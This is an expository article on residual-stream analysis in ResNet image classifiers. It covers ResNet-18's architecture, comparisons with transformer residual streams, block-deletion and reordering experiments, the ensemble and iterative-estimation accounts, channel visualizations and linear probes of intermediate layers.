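# Residual-stream analysis in ResNet image classifiers

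## What a residual stream is, in transformers and in ResNets

A residual network, or ResNet, is a neural network for recognizing images. Its layers are arranged in small groups called residual blocks. Each block adds its output to its input, whereas an ordinary network would pass on only the output. The network therefore carries a running sum that gains a term at every block. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, call such a sum the residual stream. At the end of the network, a classifier turns the sum into one score, or logit, for each class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

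*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNets to fix a training problem. Beyond a certain depth, adding layers to an ordinary network made it worse, even on its own training images. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5%, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution. ResNets make it easier to find. If H(x) is the output that a few layers ought to produce from an input x, the layers learn only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and a shortcut adds x back. To pass x along unchanged, the layers' weights only have to shrink towards zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and an ensemble of deeper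 ResNets won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest.

Much early interpretability work studied image models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the research from images of what AlexNet's filters respond to (2014), through the "Circuits" research programme of 2020, to later work on language models. But the most thoroughly studied image model, InceptionV1, has no residual stream, as Longon (2024) notes in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*. Researchers therefore developed many of the tools for analysing residual streams on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. How well those tools suit a ResNet depends on architectural details, nearly all of which the smallest standard ResNet has.

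### One image through ResNet-18

ResNet-18 is named for the 18 layers with weights on its main path: one convolution at the start, sixteen more in eight residual blocks, and a linear classifier at the end. The input is a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the results across all input channels. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge will respond to one anywhere in the picture. Each filter produces one feature map, or channel, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two steps at a time, which halves the height and width of the output.

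ResNet-18 first applies 64 filters of size 7 × 7 at stride 2, then max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window, also at stride 2. The resulting 64 maps of size 56 × 56 are the first state of the residual stream. The stream then passes through four stages, each consisting of two blocks with the same number of channels and the same resolution.

| Point in the network | Height × width | Channels | Numbers in total |
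|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| After the first convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| After max pooling | 56 × 56 | 64 | 200,704 |
| Stage 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 200,704 |
| Stage 2 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 100,352 |
| Stage 3 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 50,176 |
| Stage 4 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 25,088 |
| After spatial averaging | 1 × 1 | 512 | 512 |
| After the linear classifier | none | 1,000 logits | 1,000 |

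Kaiming He and colleagues doubled the number of filters whenever the feature map's height and width halved, so that each layer would take about the same amount of computation. This leaves a quarter of the positions with twice as many numbers at each, so the stream holds half as many numbers in each stage as in the one before. Stage 4 has 49 positions, spaced 32 pixels apart in the original image, with 512 numbers at each.

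The last two steps are simple. The network averages each channel over its 49 positions, and the classifier computes the logit of class c as

logit(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(c, k) · mean(k),

where mean(k) is the average of channel k, w(c, k) is a learned weight and b(c) a learned constant. Both steps are linear apart from that constant. Averaging also discards where in the image a channel was active, so a dog on the left and the same pattern of activity on the right produce the same logits.

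Longon names the blocks by stage and order within the stage, from 1.0 and 1.1 up to 4.0 and 4.1, following torchvision, a widely used software library for image models. Within a block, researchers usually study a single channel or a single neuron, which in a convolutional network means one channel at one spatial position. Feature visualization is one way to find out what a channel or neuron responds to. An optimization procedure adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to make the chosen channel or neuron as active as possible, and the researcher looks at the resulting image.

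### Inside a block

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), acts on each number separately, replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving the rest unchanged. Without it, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear map.

Batch normalization is an aid to training that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed. During training the network handles images in small batches. For each channel, the operation takes the mean and variance over all images in the batch and all positions in the map, shifts and scales the channel to mean 0 and variance 1, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β. A training image's activations thus depend on which other images happen to share its batch. At test time this dependence disappears, because the operation switches to a fixed mean E and variance Var, estimated from the training data. What is left is

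y = a·x + b, with a = γ / √(Var + ε) and b = β − a·E,

where ε is a small constant for numerical stability. This is a fixed affine map, that is, one multiplier and one offset per channel, the same for every image and every position. When a batch normalization comes straight after a convolution, an analyst can multiply it into the convolution's weights and forget about it.

A block in ResNet-18 runs through convolution, batch normalization, ReLU, convolution, batch normalization, then the addition, then a final ReLU. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* has exactly this order. With h for the stream before the block and h' for the stream after it:

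h' = ReLU(h + F(h))

F(h) = BN₂(conv₂(ReLU(BN₁(conv₁(h)))))

This is called the post-activation design because an activation function comes after the addition. Each value of F(h) is added to the value of h at the same channel and position. Both convolutions use 3 × 3 filters, so what a block adds at one position depends on a 5 × 5 neighborhood of the stream. F(h) does not pass through a ReLU before the addition, so a block can subtract from the stream as well as add to it.

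The final ReLU puts a limit on subtraction. Suppose a channel holds 2 at some position and the block adds −3. The sum is −1, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the next block receives the same 0 that it would have received had the block added −2 or −10. Two blocks in a row give

h₂ = ReLU(ReLU(h₀ + F₀(h₀)) + F₁(h₁)),

which is a nested expression and only becomes a plain sum where neither ReLU has anything to clip.

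He and colleagues measured the size of each layer's output in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Residual layers generally had weaker responses than the layers of comparable plain networks, and each layer of a 110-layer ResNet changed the signal less than each layer of a 20-layer one. This fits the idea that many blocks each make a small change to the stream, at least in deep networks. ResNet-18 has only eight blocks, so each may have to change the stream more.

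Three of those eight blocks cannot use the plain shortcut. Blocks 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 open a new stage, and their output has twice as many channels and half the height and width of their input, so the two tensors do not match. In these downsampling blocks a convolution and a batch normalization replace the plain shortcut:

h' = ReLU(BNₛ(convₛ(h)) + F(h))

The shortcut convolution has 1 × 1 filters and a stride of 2, so it uses every second position in each direction and skips three quarters of the positions. The 3 × 3 filters inside F still cover every position. The shortcut also mixes all the old channels into each new one, so channel 12 of stage 2, for example, need not have anything to do with channel 12 of stage 1.

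Remixing the channels with a learned shortcut was a design choice. For their own comparison of 18-layer networks, He and colleagues used a shortcut without weights, which copied every second position of the old channels and filled the new channels with zeros, so each old channel stayed separate. On a 34-layer network, the learned shortcut had a slightly lower error than zero-filling (24.5% against 25.0%), and they concluded that learned shortcuts were not essential. Torchvision uses the learned version, so the pretrained networks that most researchers download remix their channels three times.

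ResNet-50 and larger ResNets follow the same plan, but each block has three convolutions: a 1 × 1 layer that reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 layer, and a 1 × 1 layer that restores it. The stream is four times wider than in the smaller ResNets, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels in the four stages.

### The pre-activation design

A few months after the first paper the same team took the ReLU off the stream. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved batch normalization and ReLU inside the block, in front of each convolution, and left nothing after the addition:

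h' = h + F(h)

F(h) = conv₂(ReLU(BN₂(conv₁(ReLU(BN₁(h))))))

Substituting one block's equation into the next now gives a plain sum for any depth L:

h_L = h₀ + F₀(h₀) + F₁(h₁) + … + F_{L−1}(h_{L−1})

The stream at any point is the sum of the first state and the outputs of all the blocks so far. These terms depend on one another, because each block computes its output from a stream that earlier blocks have changed, but they remain separate, and the first state stays in the sum unscaled however many blocks follow. A plain network's state is not a sum of this kind, because each layer transforms the whole output of the layer before it. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) covers both ResNet designs with a single formula, h' = σ(h + F(h)), where σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU in the first design and the identity in the second.

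Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its activation with zero or an average, to measure how much the network's behavior depends on it. This has a clear meaning in a residual network because each block adds a separate term, F(h), to its input h. Setting F(h) to zero in one block leaves h in place, so the next block still gets an input of the right shape, whereas removing a layer from a plain network cuts the only path from input to output.

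The team wanted to make training easier, and their experiments give evidence of how much the clean path matters. The baseline was a 110-layer post-activation ResNet with a 6.61% error on CIFAR-10 (all figures are medians of five runs). Halving both the shortcut signal and the block's output raised the error to 12.35%. Putting a 1 × 1 convolution on every shortcut raised it to 12.22%, even though the convolutions could have learned to copy their input. Moving the last ReLU to just before the addition gave 7.84%. F(h) is then never negative, so the values in the stream can never decrease. The full pre-activation design did slightly better than the baseline, at 6.37%.

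The advantage was large only in very deep networks. With 1,001 layers the error fell from 7.61% to 4.92%, while for a 152-layer network on ImageNet it fell from 21.3% to 21.1%. The researchers attributed this difference to how often the ReLU clips the sum h + F(h). In networks of moderate depth, such as one with 164 layers, the sum was more often above zero after some training, so the ReLU did not clip it. Since h is never negative, the sum drops below zero only when F(h) is negative and larger in magnitude than h. Clipping was more frequent with around 1,000 layers. These observations were qualitative and came from networks trained on CIFAR-10. They make the plain sum a reasonable first approximation for a post-activation network, but its accuracy needs to be measured in each model.

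Even the pre-activation stream is not additive throughout. He and colleagues note that their derivation does not strictly hold across blocks that change the feature-map size, and suggest applying it within each stage. In the blocks that change the size, the activation comes before the shortcut convolution, so a ReLU acts on the shortcut. Another activation follows the last addition, between the stream and the spatial average.

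### The transformer's stream

A transformer language model works on text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector of fixed length, the embedding. Then two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between tokens: each of its heads, which work in parallel, computes for every token how much weight to give the tokens it can look at, and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer) processes each token by itself, with a linear map to a longer vector, a nonlinear function, and a linear map back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods for language models, write the updates as follows, leaving out normalization as is common in this field:

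x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x' = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x is a table with one row per token and one column per dimension, and it keeps that shape from the first layer to the last.

The equations are those of a pre-activation ResNet. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) added an interpretation that centers on the stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. The paper uses "read" and "write" only for linear maps. A layer reads from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix to obtain its input, and writes to the stream when it multiplies its result by another matrix and adds the product back.

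If layers read from and write to the stream linearly, an analyst can multiply the writing matrix of one layer by the reading matrix of a much later one. The product, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, describes how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. Linearity also lets layers use different directions in the stream for different information, and whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information this way.

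Many neurons share the stream's limited dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. This suggests superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated things.

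The additive form is part of the architecture, so it holds for transformers of any size. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021), however, studies only small models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and it sets layer normalization aside. Layer normalization rescales each token's vector by the vector's own mean and spread every time a layer reads it, so analysts can absorb it into the neighboring weights only up to a factor that varies with the input. Batch normalization at test time has no such factor, which makes ResNets easier to analyze in this one respect.

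In other respects, ResNets are harder to analyze than transformers. Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote that even ResNets, the widely used architecture most similar to transformers, apply nonlinear functions to the stream or at the points where blocks access it. A post-activation block reads the stream linearly, since its first convolution acts directly on h, and it also writes linearly, but a ReLU then sets negative values in the sum to zero. A pre-activation block leaves the sum unchanged and reads it through a ReLU. In both designs, a nonlinear step comes between one block's write and the next block's read, so virtual weights between blocks are at best an approximation.

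### Where the two streams differ

A convolutional network does not need an activation function on its residual stream. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao et al., 2022) starts from a ResNet-50 and changes it step by step to resemble a transformer for images, without adding attention. In the resulting ConvNeXt block, a 7 × 7 convolution first handles each channel separately. Then come layer normalization, a 1 × 1 convolution to four times as many channels, a GELU (a smoother relative of the ReLU), and a 1 × 1 convolution back to the original width. The GELU is the block's only activation function, so the stream passes through none after the addition, and the block reads the stream as linearly as a transformer layer does. Reducing the activation functions to one per block raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.6% to 81.3%.

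The standard ConvNeXt still has stages. Its smallest version goes from 96 channels to 768, with separate downsampling layers between stages instead of convolutions on the shortcut. Liu and colleagues also trained versions that keep the same width and 14 × 14 grid throughout, and these were about as accurate as image transformers of the same size (82.0% against 81.8% for the middle size). These versions have a residual stream very close to a transformer's, but most research on ResNets has studied other kinds of network.

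The residual stream of an ordinary post-activation ResNet-18 differs from a transformer's in four main ways. The last column of the table lists what each difference affects, including two ideas from work on transformers. The logit lens applies a model's own final classifier to an intermediate state of the stream. A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that the architecture or training favors, so that features tend to line up with single channels.

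| | Transformer language model | ResNet-18 | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the stream | Fixed | 64, 128, 256, then 512 channels | The final classifier fits only the last stage, which limits the logit lens; channels have no fixed identity across stages |
| What the stream is spread over | Tokens, the same number throughout | Image positions, from 56 × 56 down to 7 × 7 | Anyone reading the stream has to choose positions or average over them |
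| After each addition | Nothing | ReLU | The stream is no longer an exact sum of block outputs; single channels may form a privileged basis |
| Normalization | Layer normalization, which depends on the input | Batch normalization, fixed at test time | An analyst can merge it into the convolutions exactly |

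## 2015–2017: deleting and reordering blocks

When ResNets appeared, researchers usually thought of a deep network as a hierarchy of features, with early layers detecting edges, later layers combining them into shapes, and the last layers responding to whole objects. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) calls this the representation view, in which each layer computes a new level of representation from the previous layer's output. If this view is correct, removing one layer from a trained network should leave the next layer with an input it cannot use, and accuracy should fall to roughly the level of guessing.

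The first evidence against this prediction came from highway networks, slightly older relatives of ResNets. A highway layer computes

y = H(x)·T(x) + x·(1 − T(x)),

where H is an ordinary layer and T is a learned gate with values between 0 and 1. With T set to zero, the layer copies its input. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, closed the gates of one layer at a time in trained networks with 50 hidden layers and no convolutions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, closing an early layer raised the error considerably, but layers 15 to 45 hardly mattered. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, about the first 40 layers mattered. The digit network had apparently left most of its depth unused, while the network with the harder task had not.

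### Unraveling three blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, carried the experiment over to ResNets and proposed an explanation, the unraveled view. It starts from the pre-activation equation h' = h + F(h). Take three blocks and substitute each equation into the next:

h₁ = h₀ + F₀(h₀)

h₂ = h₀ + F₀(h₀) + F₁(h₀ + F₀(h₀))

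h₃ = h₀ + F₀(h₀) + F₁(h₀ + F₀(h₀)) + F₂(h₀ + F₀(h₀) + F₁(h₀ + F₀(h₀)))

The starting state h₀ appears eight times in the last line, once for each path from input to output. One path takes the shortcut at all three blocks, three go through F at one block, three go through F at two blocks, and one goes through F at all three. Each path takes either F or the shortcut at every block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths.

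Deleting one of a ResNet's n blocks removes the half of its 2ⁿ paths that run through that block and leaves the other 2ⁿ⁻¹ intact, whereas a plain network has only one path, which deleting any layer breaks. Veit and colleagues therefore compared a ResNet to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions get only slightly worse when a few of the models are removed.

### Deletion and shuffling

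Veit et al. (2016) ran their main test on a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. After training, they removed the residual function F from one block at a time, so that the block passed its input through unchanged. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, a plain convolutional network, with 128 channels in every layer so that any layer could be removed without a shape mismatch.

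Deleting any single layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, an error of about 90% with ten classes. In the ResNet, deleting a downsampling block had a modest effect, and no other single deletion made a noticeable difference. A 200-layer ResNet with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet, behaved similarly, and its downsampling blocks again mattered more than the rest.

When Veit and colleagues deleted F from a downsampling block, they left the shortcut's projection convolution in place. Their experiment therefore did not test whether a ResNet can do without the layers that remix its channels.

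*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) suggests that shortcut convolutions do important work. Jastrzębski and colleagues repeated the single-block deletions on CIFAR-10 with four architectures. Two had no convolutions on the shortcuts: a network of ten blocks with constant width and resolution, and a network of thirty blocks with average pooling between its stages. In both, deleting one of the first few blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks hardly mattered. The other two, a ResNet-110 and a wider, shallower ResNet, each had two shortcut convolutions, and no single deletion did drastic damage. In the networks without shortcut convolutions, the first blocks also made much larger changes to the stream, up to twice the size of the stream. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that some part of a network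 has to build new representations, and that shortcut convolutions do most of this where they exist. If so, the tolerance to deletion that Veit and colleagues observed depended partly on the shortcut convolutions, which they did not delete.

They also deleted several random blocks at once. With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, the error was around 20%, against about 6% for the full network. They describe this as a slight drop in performance, though it means roughly three times as many mistakes. With twenty blocks deleted, performance dropped severely. In between, the error rose smoothly, which they took to be characteristic of an ensemble.

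Veit et al. (2016) also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks and measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between the old order and the new. They swapped only blocks with matching dimensions and left the downsampling blocks in place, so every swap stayed within a stage. The error rose smoothly with the amount of disorder, as it had with the number of deletions. On the representation view, this result is more surprising than the deletion result, because reordering puts later processing steps before the ones they should build on.

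These experiments used very deep networks, and shallower ones may be much less tolerant of such changes. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) describes a similar experiment that removed random blocks at test time. ViT-B, an image transformer, lost almost all its accuracy when a third of its blocks were removed. The paper leaves ResNet out of the comparison, describing it as "much more fragile than ViT-B". Removing a single block from ResNet-18 takes out an eighth of the network's blocks, and three of the eight are downsampling blocks.

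Transformer language models tolerate the deletion of a single layer well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports in an appendix that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely affected how well the model predicted text.

### Short paths and the gradient

Veit and colleagues also asked which paths matter during training. Training adjusts weights according to the gradient, which describes how the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) changes with each weight. The gradient travels backward from the output and tends to shrink as it passes through more layers.

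With 54 blocks, path lengths follow a binomial distribution centered on 27 blocks, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. To measure what paths of each length contribute, Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the whole trained network and then sent the gradient back along a single path. The gradient passed only through F at k randomly chosen blocks and only through the shortcut at the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each length k. The size of the gradient reaching the input fell roughly exponentially with k.

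Multiplying the gradient size at each path length by the number of paths of that length gave each length's total contribution to the gradient. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Each block has two convolutions, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep.

The multiplication adds up magnitudes and ignores direction, so it would miss any cancellation between paths. A second experiment supports the conclusion more directly. Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks in each training step, which centers the path lengths on 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the network trained in full. The difference was not statistically significant, so long paths were evidently not necessary for training this network.

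The short paths also help the ensemble account with an awkward number. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand. (The paper gives a factor of roughly 10⁻⁶, which appears to be a slip.) An ordinary ensemble of that size would give almost the same average if it kept a random thousandth of its members, yet the ResNet's error tripled. Veit and colleagues point out that deletion does not remove paths at random. If d of n blocks are missing, the fraction of paths of length x that survives is

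C(n − d, x) / C(n, x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With ten of 54 blocks missing, this works out to 34% of the paths through five blocks, 10% of those through ten, 1.5% of those through 17, and 0.04% of those through 27. With twenty missing, only 0.5% of the ten-block paths are left. On this account, performance holds up for as long as enough short paths remain.

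### Tolerance without independence

Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths "do not strongly depend on each other", but the paths are not separate models. The formula for h₃ is a sum of four terms, and splitting it into eight, one for each path, would require F₁ and F₂ to be linear. They are nonlinear because they contain ReLUs. For example, ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) is 2, while ReLU(2 − 3) is 0. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) make this objection in *Wider or Deeper* and conclude that the number of sub-networks grows linearly with the number of blocks. Two blocks give three sub-networks, and n blocks give n + 1.

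The exponential count is exact for gradients, as a referee remarks in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). By the chain rule, the derivative of h₃ with respect to h₀ is

(I + F₂′)(I + F₁′)(I + F₀′),

where I is the identity and each F′ is the derivative of a block's function. Derivatives are linear maps, so the product does expand into eight terms. Each F′, however, depends on the current state of the stream, to which all the earlier blocks have contributed.

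Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, give the ensemble idea a more careful form. They multiply each block's output by a factor λ, which is 1 in an ordinary ResNet, and expand the whole stack of blocks in powers of λ:

h + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(h) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ Fⱼ′(h)Fᵢ(h) + …

The first sum has one term per block, with every block acting on the same initial state h. The second has one term for each pair of blocks and describes how the earlier block's small change affects the later block. The number of terms still grows exponentially with depth if all orders count. Dherin and Munn regard the formula as a proof of the ensemble view, but they also say the paths share parameters and are not independent.

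The same formula suggests why deleting and shuffling blocks do so little harm. If every block's output is small, the first sum dominates. Deleting a block removes one small term from that sum. Swapping two blocks doesn't affect the first sum, only the terms for pairs and larger groups, which are even smaller. Neither explanation assumes that the network is a collection of independent models.

Block outputs are small in very deep ResNets. One NeurIPS referee had offered this as a simpler explanation of the deletion results and mentioned having checked it experimentally. Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) published measurements in *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*. They trained a ResNet-110 with 18 blocks per stage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that each block's output was tiny compared with its input, except in the first block of each stage. This fits the deletion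 results well, since removing the downsampling blocks was what had a visible effect. Across networks of different depths, the average size of a block's output was roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks, so ResNets with few blocks should tolerate deletion less well.

The same referee also suggested that the ensemble could be an "echo chamber" in which all members vote the same way. Such an ensemble would also survive the loss of members. A network may tolerate the deletion of a block because the remaining blocks duplicate its function or compensate for its absence. Blocks are independent if each one's contribution stays the same whatever the others do, which can only be tested by removing blocks in combination.

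Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ablated layers in a different kind of image model. In MambaVision's later stages, both attention layers and Mamba layers write to the residual stream. Mamba layers process image positions in sequence. In the smallest version of the model, Kousar and Zia replaced the output of one layer at a time with its average, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. Ablating all six attention layers together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their single effects. Ablating all six Mamba layers together lowered it by 3.7 times the sum of their single effects.

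They also added a control to the single ablations. For each layer, they took the change that the ablation made to the stream, shuffled it across channels, and applied the shuffled version instead. This kept the size and location of the change but made it unrelated to what the layer computed. Averaged over the layers, the shuffled changes did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablations. A small drop in accuracy after a deletion may therefore reflect how sensitive the network is at that point more than what the block contributes. In two other image models, however, the real and shuffled changes did differ in their effects.

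Veit and colleagues ran no such control, and the MambaVision figures do not apply to ResNets. Their results still hint at a similar joint effect. Deleting ten blocks added about 14 percentage points of error, although most single deletions had no noticeable effect. Part of that increase may come from random draws that included a downsampling block.

### Refining the same features

Greff and colleagues proposed a rival account, which they call unrolled iterative estimation. In their view, all the blocks in a stage work on the same set of features: the first block makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the later blocks refine it. A new level of representation begins only where the channel count and resolution change. If a channel responds to a simple shape after the first block of a stage, it should respond to the same shape more accurately after the last block.

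This view explains the same experiments differently. When a block is deleted, the next one receives a somewhat noisier estimate of the features it normally works on, and can still function much as before. Blocks within a stage can swap places because their inputs and outputs are all estimates of the same features. Greff and colleagues also argue from the residual equation that, to replace a feature with a new one, a block would have to subtract the old value exactly, which should be at least as hard to learn as copying it. The outputs of residual blocks would therefore tend to stay close to their inputs.

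They formalize the idea with a condition on averages. Let aᵢᵏ be the value of feature i after block k, and Aᵢ the unknown value towards which the feature converges on a given image. The estimates should be right on average over all images:

E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0.

Subtracting the condition for one block from the condition for the next gives E[aᵢᵏ − aᵢᵏ⁻¹] = 0. In a residual network this difference is the block's output, Fᵢ, so E[Fᵢ] = 0. If a block increases a feature on some images, it must therefore decrease it by the same total amount on others.

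The "echo chamber" referee noted that nothing in the architecture prevents a block from adding the same constant to the stream on every image, because later blocks could learn to work with the shifted values. Deleting such a block would remove the constant and disrupt the later blocks. The deletions did not have this effect, so the blocks evidently were not adding large constants.

Greff and colleagues tested the condition on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ran 5,000 validation images through the network, recorded the output of every block, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the estimation error, then averaged both over all channels and positions in each block. In the first three stages, the mean error was close to zero and the standard deviation fell from block to block. In stage four, which has three blocks, the earlier blocks underestimated the final values, and Greff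 and colleagues suggest that this stage is a weakness in the architecture. The classifier takes its input from stage four, so the account fits worst for the features that most directly affect the prediction.

Even in the other stages, a zero average is weak evidence that a channel keeps its meaning. Suppose a channel has the value 1 on pictures of dogs and 0 on pictures of cars. After the next block, it has the value 0 on dogs and 1 on cars. With equal numbers of each, the average difference is zero, although the channel has switched from dogs to cars. Averaging over channels weakens the test further, because an increase in one channel can cancel a decrease in another.

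Batch normalization also brings the average of F close to zero, regardless of what the features mean. In a ResNet-50, it is the last operation before the addition, so the average of F in a channel is about equal to the learned shift β, whatever the preceding convolutions compute. Greff and colleagues suggest that batch normalization could encourage iterative estimation by keeping the mean of F at zero. But then we would expect a mean near zero from blocks that replace features as well as from blocks that refine them. The ReLU after the addition complicates this slightly because it can only raise the sum, so a negative β would have to compensate.

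The falling standard deviation is better evidence, because a switch from dogs to cars would show up in it. How strong this evidence is depends on what was used in place of the unknown A, which the description of the test does not specify. The natural choice is the output of the stage's last block. The last block's error would then be zero by definition, and the error before it would tend to shrink even if the blocks made unrelated random changes, because fewer changes remain. Jastrzębski and colleagues later defined refinement differently, as small steps that reduce the loss, which does not require channels to keep their meaning.

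### Single channels across blocks

A more direct approach is to look at one channel after each block. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) did this in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, a Berkeley course project and the earliest such study of ResNets covered here. They took a channel in a pretrained ResNet-50 and, after each of three successive blocks in a stage, found the nine ImageNet validation images that activated it most strongly. They then used guided backpropagation, which traces an activation back to the pixels, to show which parts of each image were responsible.

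| Channel | Stage | How chosen | What changed over the three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | At random | Complex line patterns, increasingly selective |
| 79 | 1 | At random | No substantial change |
| 150 | 1 | At random | Slightly curved dark lines, then loops and tighter curves |
| 210 | 1 | At random | Nothing recognizable, then parallel lines |
| 400 | 2 | By hand | A spot of light, then a spot of light with its surroundings |
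| 7 | 4 | At random | Men in suits in seven of the nine images, finally in all nine |
| 149 | 4 | At random | A mosaic pattern, with little change |
| 1068 | 4 | At random | Truss structures and a perfume bottle, later mostly satellite dishes and cranes |
| 1620 | 4 | At random | Strong responses to horned animals, which disappear by the last block |
| 1660 | 4 | By hand | Tandem bicycles in one, then six, then all nine images |

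Chu and colleagues interpret these pictures as showing refinement, and Greff and colleagues reprint one set to support their account. That set shows a channel that comes to respond to bright reflections. The channel appears to be channel 400, one of the two chosen by hand. The tandem bicycles, the clearest example in the table, were also chosen deliberately.

The eight randomly chosen channels are less uniform. Channels 7, 12 and 150 fit the idea of refinement well, and 79 and 149 hardly change. Channel 210 acquires a recognizable feature only after the first block, and channel 1620 loses its response to horned animals, which could equally be called replacement. Eight channels are a small sample, given that stage 1 has 256 and stage 4 has 2,048. A channel's nine top images also don't show its moderate responses, which make up most of its activity. Longon later systematically compared channels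 before and after each block in ResNet-18 and found that a block mostly passes some channels along and overwrites others.

Some continuity comes from the architecture itself, because the shortcut tends to preserve strong activations unless the block counteracts them. AlexNet, which has no shortcuts, offers a rough comparison. Chu and colleagues found few pairs of channels in its fourth and fifth convolutional layers that shared more than one top image.

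They did not follow channels from one stage to the next, because channels have no obvious counterparts across a downsampling block. A preliminary search for channels that shared top images usually found more than one counterpart after the block for each channel before it, and these counterparts became less similar to each other over the following blocks.

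## 2016–2024: reading the class prediction from intermediate layers

Top images show what one channel responds to, but someone has to interpret every picture. Researchers can test a whole state of the stream at once by measuring how well it predicts the image's class. Three methods do this. Each applies a linear map to an intermediate state h to get one score per class, and they differ in where the map comes from:

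- Linear probe: scores = P·h + q, where P and q come from training on the correct labels.
- Logit lens: scores = W·h + b, where W and b are the weights and constants of the model's own classifier.
- Tuned lens: scores = W·(A·h + a) + b, where A and a come from training to reproduce the model's final output.

In a ResNet, h usually stands for the stream after averaging each channel over all positions. None of the three methods changes the model.

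### Linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer of an already trained network. Fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and differences between probes mostly reflect differences between layers.

A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract class information from a layer, not how much of it the layer contains. A layer can only pass on or lose information about the class, so the pixels contain at least as much as any later state. Yet a linear probe on the pixels misclassified 99% of ImageNet validation images.

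Alain and Bengio put a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a pretrained ResNet-50:

| Stage | Channels | Probe error after each block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| 2 | 512 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41%, 39%, 31% |

The error falls after every block but one. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising, because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

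Probes on later stages have more channels to read, so part of the improvement between stages could come from width alone. But width is constant within a stage, and the error still fell from 77% to 51% in stage 3. Averaging over positions also puts early layers at a disadvantage because it discards the arrangement of their edges and textures.

Alain and Bengio hoped the probes would help settle whether blocks refine one representation or build new ones. The steady drop in probe error is compatible with both, because a block would lower the error whether it replaced half its channels with more useful ones or sharpened the existing ones.

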